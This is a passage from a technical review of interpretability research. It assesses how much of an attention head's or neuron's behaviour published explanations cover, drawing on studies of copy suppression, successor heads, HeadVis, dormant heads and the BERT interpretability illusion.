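In the "love and war" example, the contribution from "love" survives, but only the part that pushes "love" down.

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with and without the edit. They measured the difference by the *KL divergence*,

D = Σ π(t) log(π(t) / π′(t))

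where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, π(t) is its probability in the normal model, and π′(t) is its probability after the edit. D is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Let D_kept be the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_abl the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the output. Then

effect explained = 1 − (mean D_kept / mean D_abl)

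For L10H7 on OpenWebText, this came to 76.9%.

The measure is the coverage formula with particular choices of e and a. Set e(x) = D_abl(x) and a(x) = 1 − D_kept(x) / D_abl(x). The product e(x)a(x) is then D_abl(x) − D_kept(x), and averaging over the text gives

C = (mean D_abl − mean D_kept) / mean D_abl

which is the effect explained. The only difference is that a(x) has no cut-off at zero. If copy suppression alone distorts a prediction more than removing the head would, that prediction counts against the explanation, so C with the cut-off would be at least as high. And because D is never negative, errors in opposite directions can't cancel, as they can in loss recovered.

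Here e(x) covers only the head's direct contribution, so it leaves out anything L10H7 does through later components. The omission is modest for this head because most of its effect on the loss is direct.

### What the 76.9% depends on

McDougall and colleagues also scored the same ablation in other ways:

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Divergence, all predictions | 76.9% |
| Divergence, the 1% of predictions where removing the head changes most | 88.1% |
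| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

Apart from the cut-off, the last row is the closest to the original definition of C, which uses the loss. It is much lower than the row above because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so errors can largely cancel in the average change.

The gap between 76.9% and 45% also arises because KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely to begin with. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.0001, and removing the head would raise it to 0.0002. The loss on that token would change by 0.69, which is a lot, but the divergence would be only about 0.00003. The researchers defined copy suppression as acting on tokens that the model already predicts strongly, so their ablation discards changes like this one, with little effect on the divergence.

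Divergence suits an auditor who wants to know what the model will usually write, but an auditor looking for rare outputs should worry about the 45%, since low-probability tokens will still come up sometimes in a widely used model.

The 76.9% also needs a baseline. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, although nobody thinks copy suppression is their main function. L10H7 still scored highest, but its lead over these heads is smaller than a comparison with zero would suggest. The paper's claim that copy suppression is "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is therefore too strong.

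### Where the missing 23.1% might be

Like any value of C, the 76.9% is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining 23.1% comes from small errors across all kinds of text or from a whole domain where L10H7 does something else.

When the researchers restricted only which tokens could contribute (the first edit), they explained 95.2% of the effect. When they restricted only what the contributions could do (the second edit), they explained 81.1%. So most of the unexplained effect comes from requiring the head to do nothing except push down the exact token it attends to.

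Some of what that leaves out is closely related to copy suppression. After "America's private prisons", for example, L10H7 suppresses "prison" as well as "prisons". In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first, and in 90% of those the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a capitalised version. As with Olah's dog neuron, a somewhat broader description of the head would cover these cases, so a second one isn't needed.

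The 95.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ablation keeps the top 5% of tokens, or 50 in a 1,000-token passage, and uses the head's real attention to each one rather than a predicted value. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when copy suppression switches on, or how strongly.

A separate test recalculated the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the model predicted that token. This recovered 25% of the head's effect, even though the test left the head's outputs alone. Allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%.

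Even the improved version went badly wrong on 57 of 6,000 predictions. In 39 of those 57, the head was attending most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than such words make up in English. The researchers think L10H7 was still suppressing copies in these cases and that their recalculation failed to detect it. That may well be right, but the failures still cluster on a kind of input that an auditor could name, and the average would not have revealed this.

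How the team built the ablation also limits what it could find. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, an informal account of the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, describes how they tried a version on OpenWebText, looked for cases it missed "even though the behaviour clearly looks like copy suppression", adjusted it and tried again, until it caught everything that looked like copy suppression. This is a sensible way to refine a description, and the rules are simple enough that overfitting is probably a small problem. But a case where L10H7 did something unrelated would never have prompted an adjustment, so the process was poorly suited to finding a second function.

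Copy suppression is very likely L10H7's main function on web text. It is still unclear whether the rest of the head's behavior includes a separate domain. The obvious way to find out would be to measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains on each kind of text. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a later reproducibility study, re-examines the head's copy suppression where a false statement in the prompt competes with a fact the model has learned.

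### The successor head

The result is very different for the successor head in Pythia-1.4B, another head with a well-understood mechanism. Few components are better explained. Gould and colleagues found similar heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also identified features that represent a number's last digit, and they could edit what the head did by adding and subtracting these features.

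Counting up accounted for only 38.2% of the head's useful contribution on ordinary text. The head also completes acronyms and takes part in greater-than comparisons, where the next number must be larger than an earlier one, as in a range of years.

A broader account of the successor head might cover both counting and greater-than comparisons, since both depend on the order of numbers. It is harder to see how the same account would extend to acronyms. So how detailed an explanation is doesn't reliably indicate how much it covers. Gould and colleagues give a more precise description of how the successor head counts than McDougall and colleagues give of when L10H7 attends, but the counting mechanism accounts for a much smaller share of what its head does.

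### Looking at heads with HeadVis

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B are small, old models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text and used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A head computes a list of numbers called a *query* at the current token and a *key* at every token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that token. HeadVis shows which tokens a head attends to and breaks each match down into pairs of learned features, which are similar to SAE latents. Such a breakdown is called an *attribution*. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a method for explaining attention through pairs of features.

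The simplest of the four cases is an induction head. Researchers usually find these heads by looking for literal repeats. But in one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", though "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The attributions showed that the query represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted a line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

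Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". A researcher who used a score based on literal repeats to decide where the heads matter would miss these matches.

### Three jobs in one head

The next head was known for measuring line width. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and, with help from heads in the layer before, works out how long the line is. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues found that it also does two other things:

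- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second part to the first.
- The model splits long words too, and the head attends from a later part to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar activations inside a head, so three apparent jobs might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They plotted these in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Separate clusters would suggest that the head has several behaviours. The queries, keys and outputs all separated into clusters that matched the three jobs.

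Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as a test. The directions that vary most may not affect what the head attends to, so two clusters can reflect a difference that doesn't matter. Two behaviours can also overlap in the plot but be separate in a direction it leaves out. Because the plot includes only pairs with large outputs, it could omit a behaviour that is always weak.

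A proper test would build three new heads, one for each job, and check that their outputs add up to the original head's output. Any difference would show how much the three jobs fail to explain. Nobody has done this for the line-width head. The evidence that its three jobs cover most of its work is that the researchers found few exceptions while browsing examples.

The three jobs could be separable in principle. Unlike a neuron, a head can write in many directions, so it can send information about years and about line width that later layers can distinguish without using any other component's output.

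### The years after 1986

The attention patterns and attributions identified the head's year behaviour but not exactly when it occurs. Both suggested that the head joins the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, with the attributions pairing a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. When the researchers put one year after another into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for 1987 to 1999.

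Luger and colleagues don't explain the cut-off. The 13 missing years are only 1.3% of the range, but that percentage understates the gap because web text surely mentions 1995 far more often than 1195.

Examples where a head is highly active can't reveal an exception like this, because the exception consists of inputs where the head isn't active. C would barely reflect it either, since wrongly including 1995 is a false alarm. The researchers found the limit by listing every input on which the explanation made a prediction and testing them all. An auditor can do the same wherever a domain is small enough to list.

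### One general job, or many specific ones

The answer-selection head got its name from multiple-choice questions, where it finds the option that the model has marked as correct and copies its letter. But none of the examples that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. They included a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of text.

PCA didn't help in this case because the activations formed one continuous cloud, but the attributions were more useful. In the examples the researchers checked, when the model was about to produce content matching something it had marked as relevant, the head attended to that content and copied it. "Answer selection" seems to be one instance of this more general behaviour.

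But the features that carried out the match differed between examples. The multiple-choice query feature, for instance, never occurred with the sentiment key feature. The head might have one job, or many jobs that follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues compared features before and after the head's key weights act on them. Several features for "this is the relevant content" were almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them close together. The head thus treats them as similar, as one would expect if it had one general job. When they ran the same analysis on the line-width head's year behaviour, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

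This kind of evidence is still missing for mixture-of-experts models, where an expert's assorted micro-domains may or may not need the same processing. It is encouraging that a study of one component can produce it, but Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples, and their conclusion that the head has one job is a "best guess". They also lack a description of that job precise enough to test. A person or another language model could use such a description to go through the dataset and flag examples that don't fit. C can't be calculated without one either, because the calculation needs a substitute for the head's output.

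### A rule that works on test sentences

The last head attends mostly between places, people and teams, and at first the pattern made no sense. In one sentence it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. In another it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The researchers guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong, and called this *same-set suppression*.

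They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in the same country, when one was actually foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights were consistent with this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between a country and its own cities averaged 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities. The query-key similarity was close to zero for cities in other countries.

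When Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, many examples didn't fit the rule. Some weren't about places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. An auditor who stopped before this step would have missed these examples, despite having a clear rule, an explanation in the weights and a score of 98%.

One puzzling case did turn out to be related. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

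Same-set suppression therefore covers more cases than the tokens alone would suggest, so some examples that seem not to fit may fit. Still, Luger and colleagues consider it only part of what the head does, even with places. The 98% measures how reliably the rule holds on sentences that the researchers designed around it. They didn't estimate what share of the head's work the rule explains.

### What studying one head can and can't establish

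Following a head across broad data can show that it has fewer or more jobs than task-based explanations suggested. L10H7 had separate names from two tasks but turned out to have one main job, and the line-width head turned out to have three jobs despite having only one name. No number of tests on the original tasks would have shown either result.

It is much harder to show that nothing is left. In this group, researchers have measured the share of effect only for L10H7 and the successor head, and both figures depend on the sampled text and on how the effect was measured. The HeadVis cases rest on browsing, which favours examples where a head is very active. Luger and colleagues also examined attention one pair of tokens at a time, so their method would miss a head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind only when it isn't.

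A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into smaller parts and finds that, in attention layers, these parts usually span several heads. Attending to the previous token is one example. If several heads jointly produce a behaviour, each may have only a small effect on the relevant domain even when their combined effect is large, so a researcher studying one head at a time could dismiss that domain for every head. Luger and colleagues suspected that heads share behaviours in this way, but their standard for confirming it was stricter. The behaviour had to be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several were viewed together. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

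This work is also slow. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing spent two intense weeks on experiments, then longer on checking and writing. Counting only the experiments, the same work on all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small would take about 17 person-years. L10H7 was probably one of the easier heads, too, since McDougall and colleagues found none as clean in larger models. HeadVis makes it quicker to find interesting heads, and Luger and colleagues report that a few hours is often enough to find one that clearly illustrates an open problem. Explaining the head takes longer, and two of the four they studied still lack a complete description.

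## Surveys of every attention head across kinds of text

Some researchers apply one quick measurement to all the heads in a model and compare the results across kinds of text, instead of explaining heads one by one. An auditor can use these surveys to see in which domains each head seems to matter, but not to explain a head precisely enough to calculate C.

### How many heads do more than one job

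Kissane and colleagues looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Each of their SAEs covers a whole attention layer, so every latent consists of 12 slices, one per head. A head's share of a latent is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all 12. For each head, one researcher took the ten latents in which the head had the largest share and inspected the text on which they were active.

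In 14 heads, all ten latents were closely related. The other 130 heads, or about 90%, had latents that seemed unrelated, which suggests that each of these heads performs at least two tasks. The researchers confirmed this by ablation for only one, head 10.2, which copies digits and continues web links.

The 90% could be wrong in either direction. A second job might not show up until the eleventh latent, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single job. But latents that look unrelated to a reader may be instances of one general job, as HeadVis suggested for the answer-selection head. The paper's summary gives the figure as "at least 90%", which is stronger than this evidence supports.

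The ranking also uses only the SAE's weights, so, like the count of an expert's domains, it doesn't show each job's share of the work.

The same latents led to a clear case of two heads in the same layer dividing their inputs. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. Kissane and colleagues measured how much attention each one gave to the token that would continue a repeated sequence. When only one token matched the earlier text, 5.5 gave the continuing token about 0.7 of its attention and 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. Head 5.1 gave it more than 0.7 only when two or more tokens matched.

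The researchers then took real passages with a longer match and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but stayed at 0.43 in head 5.5. Anyone who tested only single-token matches would conclude that head 5.1 hardly does induction.

### How a head switches off

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to it. Trained models handle this with an *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes almost nothing. The sink is usually the first token of the sequence, but it can also be a full stop.

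This works because a head's output is a weighted sum of *values*, lists of numbers the head computes from the tokens it attends to. Suppose the sink's value has a length of 0.02 and every other value has a length of 1. If the head puts 97% of its attention on the sink, its output has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.05, so it adds almost nothing to the stream even though it is still running.

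Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head *dormant* on a token when it adds almost nothing and *active* when it adds something substantial. To find out how dormancy arises, they trained a one-layer model with a single head on artificial text. In most of the text, the probabilities for each character depended only on the character before it. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one just before that letter or space.

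The feed-forward block learned the probabilities, and the head learned to copy. On the other 61 characters, the head attended to the start token. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

Guo and colleagues also worked out why training pushes a head so far in this direction. A small value makes the sink a harmless place to put attention, so training moves more attention there, and the extra attention pushes the sink's value down further. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1, the sinks didn't form.

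They then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2-7B and found it in head 25 of layer 16, counting both from zero. (One sentence of the paper has "L16H26", but the figure, the summary and the ablation all refer to head 25.) Most of the head's attention went to the sink on passages from Wikipedia, but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output made predictions much worse on GitHub but barely changed them on Wikipedia.

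An auditor who studied this head only on Wikipedia would find almost nothing to explain. The head is like an expert the router rarely picks, except that no routing log records when it is active. Guo and colleagues report that many heads switch between active and dormant in this way. They chose this one because its condition was easy to state, and most heads may not switch so clearly between code and prose.

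### Heads that matter only for some text

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, compared all the heads of Llama 2-7B on web text, code, arithmetic and four languages. They didn't ablate anything. They used attribution to divide credit for the residual stream after an attention layer, y, among the parts that add up to it. Each part is a vector z, and its score is

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

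where ‖y‖ adds up the absolute values of the entries of y. Dividing each part's proximity by the total for all parts gives its importance. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1, so the first part gets 75% of the credit and the second gets 25%.

Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. Code, addition and non-English text each relied on different heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but a few were important for only one of the two, so even "arithmetic" can be too broad to treat as a single domain.

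Ferrando and Voita checked some of these heads by calculating from their weights which tokens they promote. One code head promotes words such as "return", and another promotes "Xcode" and "iOS". The non-English heads promote tokens from several languages but not English. These results fit the importance scores and don't depend on the choice of sentences.

They found no head specific to one language, possibly because Llama 2's training data contained too little text in each language. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, did report language-specific heads, in Aya-23-8B (a model built for 23 languages), Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They used gradients to estimate how much the loss on each language's Wikipedia would rise without each head. For each language, they then switched off the top 2% of heads, excluding those that ranked high in every language.

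The table shows the effect in Aya-23-8B on *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Language | Full model | Random heads off | Language's own heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 |

In almost every case, removing a language's heads hurt performance in that language more than in any other. This is good evidence that the groups differ between languages. But Liu and colleagues removed each group as a whole, so a single head in the Hindi group could still serve several languages. The disagreement with Ferrando and Voita may come from differences in the models or in the measures.

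A smaller study, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* by Naufil (2026), removed heads one at a time in 12 late layers of Aya-23-8B. The model answered 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. Some heads affected accuracy only in English, some only in Hindi and some in both. These differences are weak evidence of specialization, because a single changed answer shifts accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and Naufil sets no threshold for ruling out chance.

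The more useful result is about 12 heads whose removal made no difference in either language. Naufil suggests they might work on a language outside the test, such as Japanese, or respond to patterns the 500 questions don't contain. They could also be backups that act only when other heads fail. The test can't distinguish any of these kinds of head from one that does nothing.

The same problem affects heads that seem to have one purpose, since an "English head" in this study might also matter for Japanese. An auditor should therefore write "no effect found on these English and Hindi questions" instead of "idle", and list the tested domains beside every claim that a head has only one job.

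### Counting inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tried 12 ways to detect inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each MMLU exam question, they scored every head and zeroed those that passed a threshold for inactivity, so the set of zeroed heads could differ between questions.

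On average, researchers could zero 12.2% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, but only 4.6% when they flagged heads by how much attention went to the first token. In one OLMo-2 model, the figures were 19.5% and 1.5%. Measuring the length of a head's output relative to the others in its layer worked best for most models. The 12.2% is slightly inflated because it uses the best of the 11 other methods for each model, and it applies only to exam answers.

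Attention to the first token was also an inconsistent measure of dormancy across tests. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers had to set the threshold at 0.077 on MMLU but at 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The MMLU threshold could flag a head that gives only 8% of its attention to the first token, which is hardly dormant. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, while a large share were in early layers on PIQA. Output length flagged similar percentages of heads in each layer on both tests, but that doesn't show that the same heads were inactive.

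Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared individual heads in 67 models across 170 documents from 17 kinds of text. For each head, they multiplied its attention to each token by the length of the vector it writes from that token, added up the results, and divided by the total for all the model's heads to get the head's share. When they ranked a model's heads by share, the ranking on one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ranking over the other documents.

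That looks like evidence against domain-specific heads, but a rank correlation leaves room for exceptions. If k of n heads moved from the very bottom of the ranking to the very top and the rest kept their order, the correlation would be

1 − 6k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 2-7B, the correlation would still be 0.953 if eight heads made this move. The shares also don't show which tokens a head attends to, so a head could do different jobs in code and prose but have the same share in both. The result does suggest that most heads write about as much in one domain as in another, and that heads like L16H25 are a minority.

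### Roles that depend on other heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that tests all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Without changing the model's weights, they adjust the gates to make the model predict a task's text as well as possible. They then continue the fit twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them.

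A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open under pressure to close, *interfering* if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the pressure.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 53% of heads were facilitating for mathematics, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common-sense questions. But the heads in these groups changed when the researchers repeated the fit with different random seeds. The table gives the range across the four models, with ten runs for each.

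| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The researchers conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that each run finds one of these sets. Some of the variation between runs may come from the fitting process itself. Still, "irrelevant" here means that the model can do the task without the head as long as certain other heads are working.

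The definition of coverage leaves out inputs that either of two heads can handle alone. Removing just one of the heads changes nothing, so e(x) is zero for both and neither head's C counts those inputs, even though removing both would break the model's behaviour.

A prompt's format can also determine which heads matter. Nam and colleagues posed six simple word tasks either as ten worked examples or as a written instruction with one example. They fitted gates on five of the tasks to disable performance in one format and preserve it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth.

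When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates that disabled the instruction format cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with worked examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates that disabled worked examples were less selective, since they also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. At least some heads therefore matter for one format and not the other, even when the task is the same.

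### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin set aside attention to sinks, which received 60% of the total, and sorted the rest by where it landed. Twelve named operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one, accounted for 82.7% of this remainder. The other 17.3% went to commas, articles and other function tokens at least 65 tokens back.

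The 82.7% measures where attention goes, not how much the model's predictions depend on it, so it is not a value of C. It also falls to about a third of all attention once sinks are included (0.827 × 0.402 = 0.33). Most of it comes from very broad categories based on distance, which reveal little about what a head does. Attention within the last 64 tokens makes up 52.5 percentage points, and attention to any content word further back makes up another 18.4.

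The median head's main operation received only 23% of its non-sink attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse and one as nearly pure. This fits the view that most heads are polysemantic, but these numbers also partly reflect how finely the categories divide attention. A head that attends smoothly over the last 64 tokens would spread its attention across five categories. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as almost purely local.

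All of these figures describe one domain, English fiction. Matching quotation marks and brackets received 0.1% of non-sink attention, and a census of code might give a very different number. Oskin tested one finding on new text by separately choosing, for each half of the novels, 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences, and 13 heads appeared in both sets. This suggests that the choice is fairly stable across novels, but it doesn't show that the same heads do the copying in a Python file.

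Oskin also states that the census involved no ablation, so a head's main operation might have little effect on the output while a rare one determines the answer.

### Why the measures disagree

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information. Attribution estimates how much the head contributes to a chosen result, such as the residual stream or the loss, and ablation shows what changes when the head is removed. A head can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

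Attention scores can select heads that the model doesn't need. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared the top 100 heads selected by such scores in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The scores used attention from either the words of the question or the last token. In three comparisons, the researchers took the heads selected in both of two settings and tested whether they were more necessary than random heads from the same layers. The shared heads were more necessary in all three comparisons when the scores used the words of the question, but in none when they used the last token.

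Attribution can overlook a head whose output opposes the others'. Suppose one part contributes (4, 1) and another contributes (−1, 0), so the sum is (3, 1). Ferrando and Voita's formula gives the second part a proximity of zero, although removing it would change the sum. The formula could underrate a head like L10H7, which suppresses copying, for this reason. It also scores contributions to the stream whether or not later layers use them.

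Gradient-based attribution, like that of Liu and colleagues, estimates a head's effect on the loss from a very small change to the head, so it can misjudge the effect of removing the head completely. It still often gives a reasonable first answer. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a gradient score correlated with the results of directly modifying heads while using less than 4% of the compute. This saving allowed the study to cover 50 translation phenomena in four models.

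Ablation comes closest to measuring what an auditor wants to know, but it can miss heads with backups. Activation patching, a related method, can hide a head's role if the model still needs that head for the comparison prompt. In one task, the model reads that something lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply a later year. Earlier researchers used a comparison prompt in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita point out that the model still has to compare numbers there, since 00 would be wrong. In their attribution scores, the heads that compare years stayed important when the year ended in 01 and became less important only when it ended in 00.

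Because attribution takes little compute, an auditor can run it on many kinds of text and then ablate the heads that score high in each domain, singly and in groups, on text from that domain. The auditor also needs to ablate some low-scoring heads, since a head that matters can get a low attribution score.

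## What the strongest examples miss in neurons and dictionary features

To find out what a neuron or an SAE latent (also called a *dictionary feature*) does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs share. The collection depends on the dataset and leaves out every input that activates the component less strongly.

### One neuron, three meanings

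In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this method on BERT, an early Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, though it is a coordinate of the final layer's output, not a unit inside a feed-forward block.

They recorded the activity of neuron 221 on three datasets. Among Quora questions, it was most active on ones about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences gave the dates of historical events. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could have written a confident explanation that the other two would have contradicted.

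To see how common this was, the team added a fourth dataset and looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

They also tried random directions, each a fixed mixture of all 768 numbers. There is no reason to expect such a mixture to represent a single concept, but both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top ten sentences for these directions. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the neuron has that meaning.

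Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset come from a different part of the space than those in another. Annotators contributed too, since some were much quicker than others to see a pattern.

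Some directions do keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but only about 7% of the trends found in one dataset held in all four.

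BERT is small and old, and the study looked at whole sentences, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. But the cause probably applies to them too, because any model that places similar inputs close together can produce the same illusion. The researchers advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### How much of the effect lies in the top examples

Even on one dataset, the strongest examples may account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A "neuron" here is a channel, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image.

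They zeroed one neuron at a time and recorded its impact I(x) on each image x. This is the average of two quantities: how much the neuron improves accuracy and how much it reduces the loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. The *top impact* of the highest-ranked fraction β is

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β / Σ |I(x)| over all images

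If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. If only the strongest examples mattered, it would be close to 1 even for a tiny β. The averages were much closer to the first case:

| Most activating images | First layer | Last group of layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
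| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

One popular method of explaining neurons looks at only the top 15 images, and another looks at the top 100.

If e(x) is |I(x)|, and an explanation is perfect on the top fraction β and useless elsewhere, then its coverage C equals the top impact TI(β). An explanation that held only for the top 100 images would have a coverage of 1.5%. An explanation based on those images may also hold for weaker activations, but we can't tell from those images alone.

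The curve probably exaggerates how evenly the effect is spread. Later layers are tuned to a neuron's usual output, so zeroing it can disturb a prediction even when the neuron carried no useful information about the image. Adding up absolute values also counts small, random changes as impact. Replacing the neuron's output with its average, instead of zero, would help show how much this matters. Still, the correction would have to be very large for 100 of the 50,000 images to be representative.

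Weaker activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing when it is most active, but to dog-like animals at lower activations. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation strength, though the kind of bird varies. Looking only at the strongest examples would give a roughly correct account of neuron 140 but miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals.

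### Explaining each band of activation

If a neuron's meaning changes with its activation, researchers can explain each range separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, do this for image models. Their method has three steps:

1. It collects all of a neuron's non-zero activations over a dataset and groups them by strength into bands.
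2. For each band, it marks the parts of every image where the neuron's activation falls in that band.
3. It searches for the label that best matches the marked parts. A label is a logical formula built from concepts that people have annotated in the images, such as "water OR sky AND NOT bird".

The match score is the area where the marked and labelled parts overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. If a band covers 100 pixels, the label covers 150, and they share 50, then together they cover 200 pixels and the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

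Earlier methods of this kind labelled neurons using only the top 0.5% of activations. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold, they got different kinds of label, so the usual cut-off had affected what researchers thought neurons did.

They warn that longer formulas can artificially raise the overlap score, and they also report other measures. *Activation coverage* is the share of a band that the label covers, which is 50% in the example (50 of 100 pixels). It is close to C for a single band, except that it measures area instead of effect on the output.

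Oikarinen and Weng instead keep one explanation per neuron but make it a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". They fit the weights to all of the neuron's activations, so the sum can include concepts that activate the neuron only weakly. The explanation is also easy to test, because anyone can calculate the activation it predicts for a new image.

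Some work on SAE latents now also samples in bands. *DECODE* (2026) divides each latent's activating examples into four bands by activation strength and takes five from each. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which compares latents across four collections of text, still generates explanations from the ten sentences with the highest activations. Sampling in bands fixes only part of the problem, since it can't show how a latent responds to Hindi if the corpus contains none.

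### Precision and recall of an explanation

*RouterInterp* scored its descriptions of experts by precision and recall, which also apply to explanations of neurons. For a neuron, precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on inputs fitting the explanation. Unlike C, recall gives every firing the same weight.

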